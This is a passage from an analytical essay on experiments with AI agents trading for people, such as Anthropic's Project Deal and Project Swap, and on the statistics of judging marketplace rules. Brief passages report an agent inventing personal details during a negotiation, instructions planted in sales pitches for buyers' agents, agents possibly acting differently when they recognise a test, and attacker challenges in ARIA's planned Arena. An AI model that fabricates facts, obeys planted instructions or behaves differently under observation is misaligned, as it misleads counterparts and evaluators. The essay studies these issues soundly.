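Some of the 11 may also have been right. Someone who would rather have a lamp at $14 than a keyboard at $11 is not mistaken in ranking the lamp higher. Anthropic treats prices and the number of deals as the outcome, and the rankings as people's perception of it. If welfare means what the principals themselves prefer, however, their rankings measure it more directly, and the evidence that Opus served people better becomes much weaker. The clearest losses are in cases like the folding bike, where the same person sold the same thing for $27 less.

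Those losses would be harder to spot outside an experiment. The survey showed people four results side by side, whereas someone with one agent in one market sees only what that agent achieved. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to choose agents by weighing better decisions against saved effort. People can easily tell how much effort an agent saves, but if they can't see how good its decisions are, they may well settle for a weak agent. Companies would then have less reason to improve their agents' bargaining. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service, but they had the same limited view of its quality.

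### A five-minute chat about books

Project Deal couldn't show how well the agents understood the people they represented. In Project Swap, Anthropic's second experiment, each employee brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then pitched the book and haggled with other people's agents on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's ranking of the same books.

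The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent ordered about 27 correctly. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers 61% agreement surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation.

It still leaves a lot of room for bad choices. Suppose a person's enjoyment of different books follows a bell curve, and the agent's estimates follow another that has a correlation of *ρ* with it. The share of pairs in the right order is then

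$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which is 61% when *ρ* is about 0.34. On the same assumptions, if the agent could pick any of the ten books, its choice would on average provide only 34% of the improvement over a random book that a perfectly informed agent could achieve. So an agent can beat guessing by a respectable margin and still miss most of what its principal would have enjoyed.

The score also treats every pair as equally important. An agent that confuses someone's ninth and tenth choices probably does no harm, since a good trader would avoid both books. People's rankings are predictions too, because they may not have read the books. Somebody might rank a novel eighth and then love it.

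With ten books, an agent could ask its principal for a full ranking. That is impractical in a market like Project Deal, where 500 items make 124,750 pairs to compare. The agent has to infer most of its principal's preferences from a few remarks, and it helps to know how much worse its trades are than they would be with a full ranking.

### Three people and three books

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. To separate the effects of poor trading from those of missing information, an analyst needs a benchmark, such as the allocation that would give people the most total enjoyment.

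Nia has brought a thriller, Omar a biography and Pia a cookbook. The table shows how much each person would enjoy each book, out of 10.

| | Thriller | Biography | Cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nia | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Omar | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Pia | 4 | 9 | 5 |

In her chat, Nia talks about the lives of explorers and forgets to mention that she loves cooking. Her agent correctly predicts her rating of the thriller but predicts a 9 for the biography and a 1 for the cookbook. The other two agents predict all of their principals' ratings correctly.

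Agents swap books in pairs, and only when both think their principals will gain. Omar's agent and Pia's agent make the first swap. Omar now has the cookbook and would rather have the thriller, but Nia's agent refuses to trade it because it wants the biography. Pia's agent won't give up the biography, so trading stops.

| Allocation | Nia | Omar | Pia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Thriller, 2 | Biography, 3 | Cookbook, 5 | 10 |
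| After trading | Thriller, 2 | Cookbook, 5 | Biography, 9 | 16 |
| Best according to what the agents believe | Biography, 6 | Thriller, 8 | Cookbook, 5 | 19 |
| Best according to what people really want | Cookbook, 9 | Thriller, 8 | Biography, 9 | 26 |

The market fell 10 points short of the benchmark. It lost 7 of those points because the agents were pursuing the wrong goal for Nia, so even perfect trading would have got them only to 19. It lost the other 3 in trading, since Nia's agent and Omar's agent could have reached 19 by swapping with each other first.

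The split changes if the analyst corrects the misunderstanding first. Suppose Nia's agent knows that she loves cooking, and Omar and Pia swap first as before. Nia's agent now accepts the cookbook in exchange for the thriller, and the total reaches 26. Calculated this way, the misunderstanding caused the whole loss of 10 points and trading caused none. The two errors interact, because a trade in the wrong order lowered the final total only when an agent wrongly refused the next trade. An analyst should therefore calculate the split both ways.

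Project Swap was meant to send everyone home with a book they would enjoy, which suggests paying particular attention to whoever does worst. The worst-off person gets 8 points under the benchmark, 5 in the best allocation according to the agents, and 2 after trading. Misunderstanding and trading each lower this minimum by 3 points, although misunderstanding accounts for most of the loss in the total.

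A ranking also doesn't show how much more someone likes their first choice than their second. If the analyst gives 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, the first method attributes 2 points of the loss to misunderstanding and 1 to trading. That is close to the original split of 7 to 3, but the choice of scale could matter much more in a market with some very strong preferences.

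### Running the same market again

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the agents' models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected how agents fared in negotiations more than the instructions did. This evidence is stronger than Project Deal's because the researchers set the instructions themselves instead of relying on what people asked for. The result still depends on which changes they tried. For instance, telling an agent to collect three offers before accepting one could have a large effect, even if telling it to be tough has little.

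Researchers can rerun a market of agents with the same books and the same interview notes, changing only one thing. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, that change must have caused the difference. Nobody can repeat a human market this way, because people remember their earlier trades.

The repetitions are needed because identical agents can produce different results. Nia's market ends at 19 points if her agent is the first to swap with Omar's, and at 16 if Pia's agent is. If each is equally likely, two runs of the same market will differ by 3 points half the time. Someone who ran each version once could mistake that difference for the effect of a new model. The average of 40 runs would usually be within half a point of the true average of 17.5. Project Deal had only two runs of each kind, and got most of its precision from comparing the same people and items across runs.

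But running a market 40 times with the same volunteers reduces uncertainty only about what these agents do for them, not for other people. If the volunteers are unusually good at describing their taste in books, every run will have the same advantage.

The principals also can't respond to what happens in a re-run. If Nia got a thriller she didn't want, she would mention cooking next time, choose another agent, or stay away. Somebody whose agent sold a bike for $38 might set a higher minimum price. But the agents still have the original notes, so the results describe the first day of a market, not how it would change as people learned from their mistakes.

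Those reactions may matter little when the change is a new model that principals can't tell apart from the old one, but they matter far more when it is a new rule, such as showing every seller's minimum price to buyers. In a re-run using old interviews, buyers would get excellent bargains, but sellers who knew about the rule would name higher minimums. The organisers would need to interview people again to tell whether the rule helped.

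### Same rules, different agents

All four runs of Project Deal used the same rules, and the re-runs in Project Swap changed the models and the instructions. Both projects therefore provide more evidence about which agent a person should want than about which rules a marketplace should adopt.

Giving every agent the same instruction is closer to a rule, though an agent may still ignore it. Erdogan and colleagues came closer still by varying only what each agent knew about the other side. A marketplace can control this disclosure, though it may have no say over which models people bring.

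*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* did compare rules, but its preferences came from the researchers. Project Swap had both real people's rankings and their agents' beliefs about them, so it would be natural to compare rules using that data. Under top trading cycles, for example, Nia's agent would point to Omar's biography and Omar's agent to Nia's thriller, so they would swap and Pia would keep her cookbook. That gives 19 points, which recovers the 3 lost in trading but none of the 7 lost because Nia's agent misunderstood her. If a market's main problem is missing information, as Anthropic found with the books, a better swapping procedure can't help much.

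Requiring agents to get their principals' approval before a deal becomes final might do more. The man with two snowboards would presumably have cancelled the second if his agent had asked him. Anthropic stresses that it doesn't recommend leaving people out like this in real markets. Approvals take time, and Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But a person in run A would have had only five or six deals to approve. The harder problem is that an agent could no longer promise to buy anything, which would change how others bargained with it.

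Another possible rule would require agents to state only facts that their principals had supplied. In one exchange, an employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. The other agent apologised for a slow reply, explaining that it had been busy moving into a new home and now had an interesting chair. The move and the chair were both invented. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog still took place, but an invented story about the condition of a car could do real harm. A marketplace could test the rule by comparing deals made with and without it.

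### Colleagues trading through Claude

The participants in both projects worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and had volunteered to let an agent trade for them. Few workplaces use agents as heavily. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees did. People with this much practice may give an agent clearer instructions than most shoppers would, so the 61% could be too high for the general public. The chats were also very short, and longer ones might produce better results for anyone.

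The participants were trading with colleagues, for small sums that Anthropic had mostly provided. A seller who expects to see the buyer at work has reasons to be fair that a stranger doesn't have. Anthropic points out that it did little to make the market competitive. It adds that companies might learn to design their sales pitches to attract agents, or plant instructions in those pitches, as the dishonest restaurants did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace.

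Every agent was also a version of Claude. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* found large differences between model families in double auctions, and between buyers and sellers. When the models decided to trade instead of continuing to adjust the price, their written reasoning also shifted from strategy towards urgency. If one company's model makes this shift sooner than another's, the gap between them in a mixed market could be larger than the gap between Opus and Haiku, or the model that does worse on other tests could come out ahead.

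Anthropic designed both experiments, ran them on its own staff and published the results. It also sells the models, so it benefits commercially from a finding that its more expensive one gets people better deals. However, it also reported that users could hardly tell the difference, which doesn't help it sell the more expensive model, and it published the full regression results for Project Deal. An independent group could repeat the book exchange with members of a public library, using agents from several companies.

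## Problems of inference that all the experiments share

Project Deal's four markets produced 782 deals, but for a question about marketplace rules, the effective sample size is much closer to four than to 782. Nearly every experiment with agents has this problem and several others that better agents would not fix.

### Why the market is often the unit

Deals in the same market affect one another. Once one agent has bought an item, the others must spend their money on something else, and a visible early sale may influence later prices. Suppose two markets have identical rules and 100 deals each. By chance, the first few sales go high in one and low in the other, later traders follow, and the average prices end up £4 apart. If prices within each market vary by about £5, a test that treats all 200 deals as independent will put the gap at 5.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical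 size of the chance error in an estimate), and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the rules differed.

The right unit of analysis is usually whatever the researcher assigned to a condition. A trading rule applies to a whole market, so the market is the unit. Anthropic assigned Opus or Haiku to individual people, so the person is a better unit for comparing the models, although one person's strong agent could still take bargains that someone else's agent could have gotten.

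Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation changes identical agents. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen model, and in the main comparison each copy got one of two briefings about how to divide a public budget. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds in some runs and didn't talk in others. Every copy took a ten-question personality test before and after. In both budget problems, their answers changed by about 0.18 points per trait more when they talked. But copies that wrote alone for 30 rounds showed about three quarters of this increase, and the rest could be chance. An agent that changes while writing alone is still independent of the others. The fact that agents in a run read one another's messages is therefore a better reason to count each run only once than the change in their answers.

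The choice of unit changed one of their results. They tested whether copies that had a briefing and conversations differed from copies that had neither. In one budget problem, the *p*-value was 0.002 when they analysed the 88 agents and 0.055 when they analysed the 11 runs. Similarly, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that several effects in simulated prediction markets were statistically significant only when the analysis ignored the correlation between results from the same team of agents.

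### Two hundred runs and four models

Running more markets doesn't fully solve the problem, because 50 markets populated by one model share that model's habits. If *n* runs are spread equally over several models, with *m* runs each, and two runs of the same model have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information about models in general as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 200 runs, four models and a correlation of 0.3, this is 200/15.7, or about 13.

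| Models | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs at *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 11 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 13 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 13 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 24 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |

So a researcher with four models gains almost nothing by going from 40 runs to 20,000, and would gain much more by adding four models. This calculation applies to claims about models in general. Someone who only wants to know how these four behave can count all 200 runs.

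A comparison of rules is often more precise than this, because each model can play under every rule, and habits that affect its results equally under all of them cancel out. The remaining variation is in how much each model gains from a rule. *Artificial Institutions*, the trading experiment in which only the rules of exchange changed, ran 200 markets, 50 with each of four models. The table shows the percentage of possible gains each model realised.

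| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Random pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The call market beat random pairs with every model, by 32 points on average. Treating each model's difference as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 48 points. The call market also beat the continuous auction by 17 points on average, but that average includes a 65-point advantage with Gemini and an 18-point disadvantage with Claude. Its interval runs from −38 to 72, so the experiment doesn't show which of these two rules would do better with a fifth model. Chupilkin calculated his intervals by resampling markets within each model,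 so they apply only to these four models. Even the wider intervals above treat the models as a random sample, although two of them come from OpenAI.

Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations this high don't by themselves show that three models are worth little more than one, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If half the events happened, two people who answered every question with a random number between 0% and 100% would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

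*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline that someone has to choose. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of each. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 70% of questions. An analyst who knew only that each scored 60% would expect 52%, and might take the extra 18 points as evidence that the models work in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more informative measure, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A designer choosing a fifth model could look for one whose wrong answers rarely match those of the first four.

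### The best of twenty rules

A search through many rules tends to pick one whose measured score is high partly by luck. Suppose a designer tests 20 equally good rules, each with a true score of 70 and a standard error of 3. The highest measured score will average about 75.6, which is 1.9 standard errors too high. This bias grows slowly with the number of rules, from about 1.2 standard errors for 5 rules to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for the 1,024 combinations of ten on-off settings.

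In practice, some rules really are better than others. If their true scores follow a bell curve as spread out as the measurement errors, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average rule is real. The designer usually doesn't know how spread out the true scores are, so it is simpler to run the winner again, along with the rule it would replace, and report only the new results. These validation runs have no selection bias because they weren't used to choose the winner. They lose that advantage if the designer dislikes the result, adjusts the rule and validates it on the same runs.

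Repeating an experiment with the same models can't show whether a rule suits only those models. If Chupilkin had used only Claude, he would have picked the continuous auction. Further runs with Claude would have confirmed that choice, even though Gemini's traders would lose 65 points under it. The remedy is to keep some models out of the search and test the winning rule on them.

In the table above, whichever model is left out, the call market has the highest average among the other three. It is also the best rule for the model left out in three of the four cases. The exception is Claude, which would lose 18 points. When Gemini is left out, the call market leads the continuous auction by only about one point, so chance results in a few markets could have changed the choice.

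Few of the experiments with agents have used both safeguards. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their final governance graph in fresh runs, but with the same three models. Koster and colleagues went further by testing their learned rules on new people.

### Details that come with a rule

The names of five trading rules can leave out many of the programmer's decisions. *Artificial Institutions* gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Each agent saw its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods, but not the best outcome.

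| Rule | When agents act | How trades form | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All at once | Software matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Once each, in random order | An agent accepts a standing offer or posts one | 2.42 |
| Random pairs | One proposal each | The pair trades if the bid is at least the asking price | 1.91 |
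| Sellers post prices | Sellers, then all buyers at once | Each buyer picks one seller | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices | Buyers, then all sellers at once | Each seller picks one buyer | 1.41 |

Some of the differences would appear with any traders. If every agent named its true value or cost, random pairing would still realise only 84% of the possible gains on average, because it sometimes puts a buyer with a value of 50 opposite a seller with a cost of 30, wasting a low-cost seller. The agents realised 56%, so about 16 of the 44 missing percentage points come from the pairing and the other 28 from what the agents did. Gemini's 81% is close to the most random pairing allows.

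When sellers posted prices, all the buyers chose at the same moment, and two who picked the same seller couldn't both trade. Letting the disappointed buyer choose again might recover many of the lost trades without changing what most people would call the rule. In the continuous auction, each agent acted only once per period, so the first to arrive had no offers to accept and couldn't improve its own offer later. That restriction, rather than the continuous auction itself, might explain the 71.5% result, which may therefore not be a good reason to reject continuous auctions.

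The choice of what to measure also matters. Random pairs produced prices closer to the competitive level than any other rule did, so a designer who looked only at prices would have picked the rule with the smallest gains. Error handling can affect a result too. The software treated most replies it couldn't read as decisions not to trade, which makes a model with untidy formatting look cautious.

Chupilkin concludes that researchers should report and vary such details as carefully as they do prompts and models. He changed whole trading rules in his own experiment, so it can't separate the effect of acting in sequence from the effect of seeing other people's offers. Separating them would require intermediate versions, such as a call market in which agents can see the bids so far. Running simple programs that always state their true values under each rule would also help show how much of a difference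 comes from the rule's mechanics.

### New versions, mixed markets and higher stakes

A marketplace's agents can change overnight when a company updates its model. Even when Fish and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 in their experiment, prices stayed well above the competitive level. In another experiment, telling agents each other's exact values had opposite effects for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A designer could not have predicted from the two experiments which result would carry over to another model.

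*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, and calls this the greatest threat to repeating a result. It recommends requesting an exact version of the model and treating every finding as specific to that version until someone tests another. A change during an experiment is worse because it can look like an effect of the rule. Zheng, Luo and Luu, in one of their checks with additional models, ran DeepSeek under one model name for the agents that talked and under another for those that didn't, without recording the exact versions. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from a change of model.

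Most markets will also contain a mixture of models. In *Artificial Institutions*, all eight traders in a market used the same model. Four models can fill eight different roles in 65,536 ways, and the experiment covered four of those combinations. Gemini's perfect score in the call market doesn't show how it would do against GPT-5. Qwen fell in the CoopEval rankings when its opponents changed, which suggests that results against one set of opponents may not hold against another. Nobody can test every mixture, but a designer can test a few dozen, drawing the models at random in roughly the proportions expected among real customers.

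Tests of single agents are a poor guide to how groups behave. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated published experiments in operations management with language models and found that the models were less likely to reproduce the human result when an experiment involved several agents. No model fully reproduced a queueing experiment, in which uninformed participants could learn from what others did. Even an agent that is able to learn from others can't do so if the informed agents' behavior reveals nothing. Adding more agents can also turn a benefit into a harm, as happened with the simulated contractors when every customer had an agent writing to them.

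Higher stakes change who takes part. The median item in Project Deal sold for $12, so nobody had a reason to spend $10,000 looking for a weakness in the market. Someone might if the same rules governed the sale of houses. Higher stakes don't guarantee more careful play, at least among people. Applicants for graduate places in Israel misreported their preferences even though their careers were at stake. A language model has no money of its own, so multiplying every price in its prompt by 1,000 tests only how it responds to large numbers and leaves out the extra effort that the owners of agents would make if the stakes were real.

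Finally, agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* measured a version of this by telling some traders about the experiment. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis ignored the correlation within teams, so it is weak evidence of a difference. An agent that infers that it is being tested might also react differently from one that has been told. Researchers can search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its decision. A stronger check is to compare the simulated results with what the same agents do in a real market under the same rules.

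### No list of all interactions

A designer who wants general rules for bargaining, shared resources and contracts has to decide which examples to test and how much each should count. Suppose rule A scores 90 in bargaining games and 50 in games about shared resources, while rule B scores 65 in both. If the two kinds of game count equally, A wins by 70 to 65. If three quarters of the games are about shared resources, B wins by 65 to 60. The choice between the rules therefore depends on the mix of games. Sampling voters is easier because an electoral register lists the whole population, whereas no such list exists for interactions.

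One approach is to classify interactions and test some of each kind. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, start from four kinds of cooperation problem and say there are probably many more. A classification helps a designer notice what the tests are missing, but it doesn't measure how common each kind is.

Another is to have a program invent the games. In November 2025, ARIA's *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* suggested a contest in which teams would submit their agents before seeing the rules of the games, some written by hand and some generated by an algorithm. Teams would be unable to prepare for particular games, and agents would be unable to rely on recalling the textbook answer. But the generator also produces some kinds of game more often than others. Suppose it makes two-player games with two choices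 each by drawing every payoff at random. Only one game in 144 will be a prisoner's dilemma, or about seven in a thousand, so a rule that solved every one of them would hardly raise the average across all the games.

A designer with a particular use in mind can often avoid the problem. A marketplace can replay a random sample of last year's orders, as Roth and Peranson did with the lists that doctors and hospitals submitted in earlier years. The result applies to that marketplace as long as its orders stay similar. For more general claims, it is more honest to publish the score for each kind of game and let readers apply their own weights, which don't matter if one rule does better in every kind of game.

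### The Scaling Trust Arena

ARIA, which funded the work on blockchain contracts, also plans to test agents in a small real economy called the Arena. According to the web page of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, which is worth nearly £50 million, agents will run organisations in a physical space in the UK, where they will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027.

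ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build the Arena, describes two kinds of test. A benchmark scores one agent on a particular skill and needs no live opponents. A challenge gives several agents tasks and security policies, such as keeping certain data private, and lets them interact. Each agent gets one score for completing its task and another for respecting its policies, because an agent could be perfectly secure by never talking to anyone, but it would then be useless. Challenges will also include attackers whose only goal is to make others break their policies. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, shared among the challenges, and £1 million for each season.

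The plans include a score for how well an agent performs across different challenges. ARIA chooses the challenges and may add or drop some every quarter, so an agent's score could rise from one season to the next because the challenges changed. Keeping a few challenges permanently would make the seasons comparable, but teams would then have time to prepare for them.

The greater difficulty for mechanism design is that the Arena is set up to compare agents rather than rules. A season of trading in one economy is also a single observation of its rules, however many sales it includes. The digital challenges are more promising. ARIA wants to release transcripts and results under a permissive licence, and says it may run challenges several times for statistical reliability. If it ran the same entrants through a challenge under two sets of rules, it could measure the effect of the rules using agents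 that competing teams had built to win.

ARIA's priorities have moved away from that kind of question. Agentic game theory was one of three main areas of fundamental research in the November thesis. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the revised thesis of 10 February, removed it as a core pillar and added research on how agents can design their own security protocols. The old text is now in an appendix, which describes the topic as "fascinating". Its open questions are what regularities real-world games share and what collection of games could train a program to find good strategies. The appendix draws a comparison with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded because real proteins are a small and regular part of everything that is chemically possible. If real interactions have similar regularities, a collection of them would provide part of the missing register. ARIA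 still funds open-ended proposals, so someone could apply to build such a collection.

### From simulation to a reversible trial

An experimenter can combine the remedies above into three stages, each requiring more resources than the last. Suppose a food-ordering platform is considering whether to hold restaurants' proposals for 30 seconds before showing them to customers' agents.

The platform begins with simulation. Before any runs, it writes down its measure of success, the rules it will try and the smallest improvement worth having, say £1 per order for customers without a loss for restaurants. It replays a sample of past orders under 20 versions of the rule, using several models, mixed markets and more than one wording, and lets the simulated restaurants adapt. It then tests the best version against the current rule in fresh runs, some of which use models it kept out of the search.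 The project stops at this stage if the improvement in the fresh runs is below £1, or if customers using any of the kept-out models end up worse off than under the current rule.

If a rule passes, the platform publishes it, invites outside teams to attack it with their own agents, and pays them for making money at other people's expense. The prize has to reflect what a real attacker could earn. A loophole that brings in £2 on each of 50,000 orders would earn £100,000 a month, so a £5,000 prize won't attract the same effort. The project stops if any team finds a strategy that wipes out the improvement and that the platform can't block. If the platform can block it, the repaired rule goes back to simulation as a new rule. Finding no loophole is reassuring only if capable teams made a serious attempt.

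The last stage is a small trial with real customers. There is a limit on what anyone can lose, and the old rule returns on a set date unless the platform decides otherwise. The platform should assign whole towns to each rule, because restaurants serving customers under both rules would adjust to the mixture. If the average gain per order has a standard deviation of about £2 across towns, the platform needs around 63 towns under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a £1 improvement. Collecting more orders per town would hardly make up for having fewer towns. The trial stops early if losses reach the limit, if restaurants start leaving, or if a scheduled interim check shows that customers are clearly worse off.

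Although the platform can restore the old rule in an afternoon, a trial is reversible only if it ends before it causes permanent harm, such as a restaurant closing. But restaurants won't rewrite their software for a rule that ends in two weeks, so in a trial that short the platform will see only how they behave before adapting. The platform could promise participating restaurants that the rule will last six months and compensate any that lose money during that time.
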